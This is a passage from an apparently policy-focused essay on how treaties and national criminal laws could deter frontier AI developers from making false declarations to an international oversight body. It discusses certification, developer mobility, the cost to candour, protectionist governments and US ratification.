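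| Certification | States with developers, and importing states if there are trade bans | Its developers get no approval | Missing laws | A powerful state that the body cannot afford to exclude |

These designs can be combined. Certification, for example, needs a standard to review against, and the text of a defined offence would supply one.

### Few host states, but mobile companies

One objection to a worldwide law is that it would be wasted effort, because very few states host frontier developers. Finke estimates that American models are about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues think that if both countries stopped development, the closest developer elsewhere would probably take a couple of years to catch up. So for now, laws in two countries would cover most of the runs that an AI body would review, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention needs laws in 193.

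Companies can move faster than legislatures. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took around 4 months to build, and a developer could rent an existing cluster sooner. The laws would therefore have to follow the people and the company as well as the chips. If the developer's home state could prosecute its own nationals and companies for false declarations made anywhere, the developer would gain little by moving its computers. It would be much harder to move everyone, get them new passports and set up a new parent company.

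This still doesn't require every state to pass a law. The states that matter most are those that host large clusters or developers' headquarters, or whose citizens run the companies. Other states could legislate later without much harm if the treaty stopped developers from setting up in them before then.

### The cost to candour

A developer that fears prosecution may tell the body as little as it can. Its lawyers may take out tentative findings, and its engineers may stop writing down their doubts. Safety regulators depend on such doubts, so making honest but mistaken judgements a crime would probably do more harm than good.

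*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a different incentive, a safe harbour from certain lawsuits for developers that join a private governance body. The body could revoke this protection if they broke its rules. Losing it could cost a company a great deal, but would matter less to one that doesn't expect to be sued. The penalty would fall only on the company, so it wouldn't threaten engineers with prison, but a manager who falsified a report would face no personal penalty either.

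The objection is much weaker against an offence limited to facts, because developers don't need the freedom to report 8×10^25 when their records show 3×10^26. The treaty could let a developer correct a report within a fixed time without punishment, unless investigators had already found the error, and could copy New Zealand's protection for truthful answers. It could also punish a failure to answer as heavily as a false answer, so that silence is riskier than candour. The developer that reported the monitoring test would then face a closer review instead of the trial it would face for hiding the test.

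### National champions

Governments that want their companies to win may be reluctant to catch them lying. Greek officials covered up the false maize papers over a levy, and an AI developer may matter far more to a government's economic and military plans. Under every design, a national prosecutor would still decide whether to prosecute, and a state that wanted to protect its developer could let the case lapse.

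An international prosecutor would solve the problem of a government that won't prosecute its own developer, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one. More realistically, a treaty could give other members access to declarations, require a state to explain in writing why it had dropped a case, and let a second state prosecute if it had jurisdiction over the manager or the cluster. In the invented case, a manager who was a citizen of another member state could face trial there even if the developer's government did nothing. Such prosecutions would reach only some managers, and a government determined to shield the developer could refuse to hand over the job records.

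But the same governments would also receive declarations from their rival's developers, and would want those to be true. Each could make its own enforcement conditional on the other's. That arrangement would be weaker than a court, but the United States and China would care more about the accuracy of each other's declarations than most OPCW members care about the accuracy of declarations from each other's paint factories.

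### American ratification

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which would be hard to get for a body with authority over American developers. Even after ratification, Congress would have to pass a separate criminal law. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it did so 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) offers an answer to the first difficulty, listing "Not requiring a treaty" among the advantages of certification. Each country could adopt the common rules as ordinary law, which in the United States takes a majority in each house of Congress and the president's signature. The plan would still need Congress, because the president cannot create a crime simply by signing an international agreement.

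The national authority design requires the least new legislation from Congress. Because section 1001 already exists, Congress would only have to require developers to report training runs and test results to a federal agency, much as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. Congress could pass such a law before any treaty existed, and the developer's false report of 8×10^25 would be a federal crime even if the figure never reached an international body.
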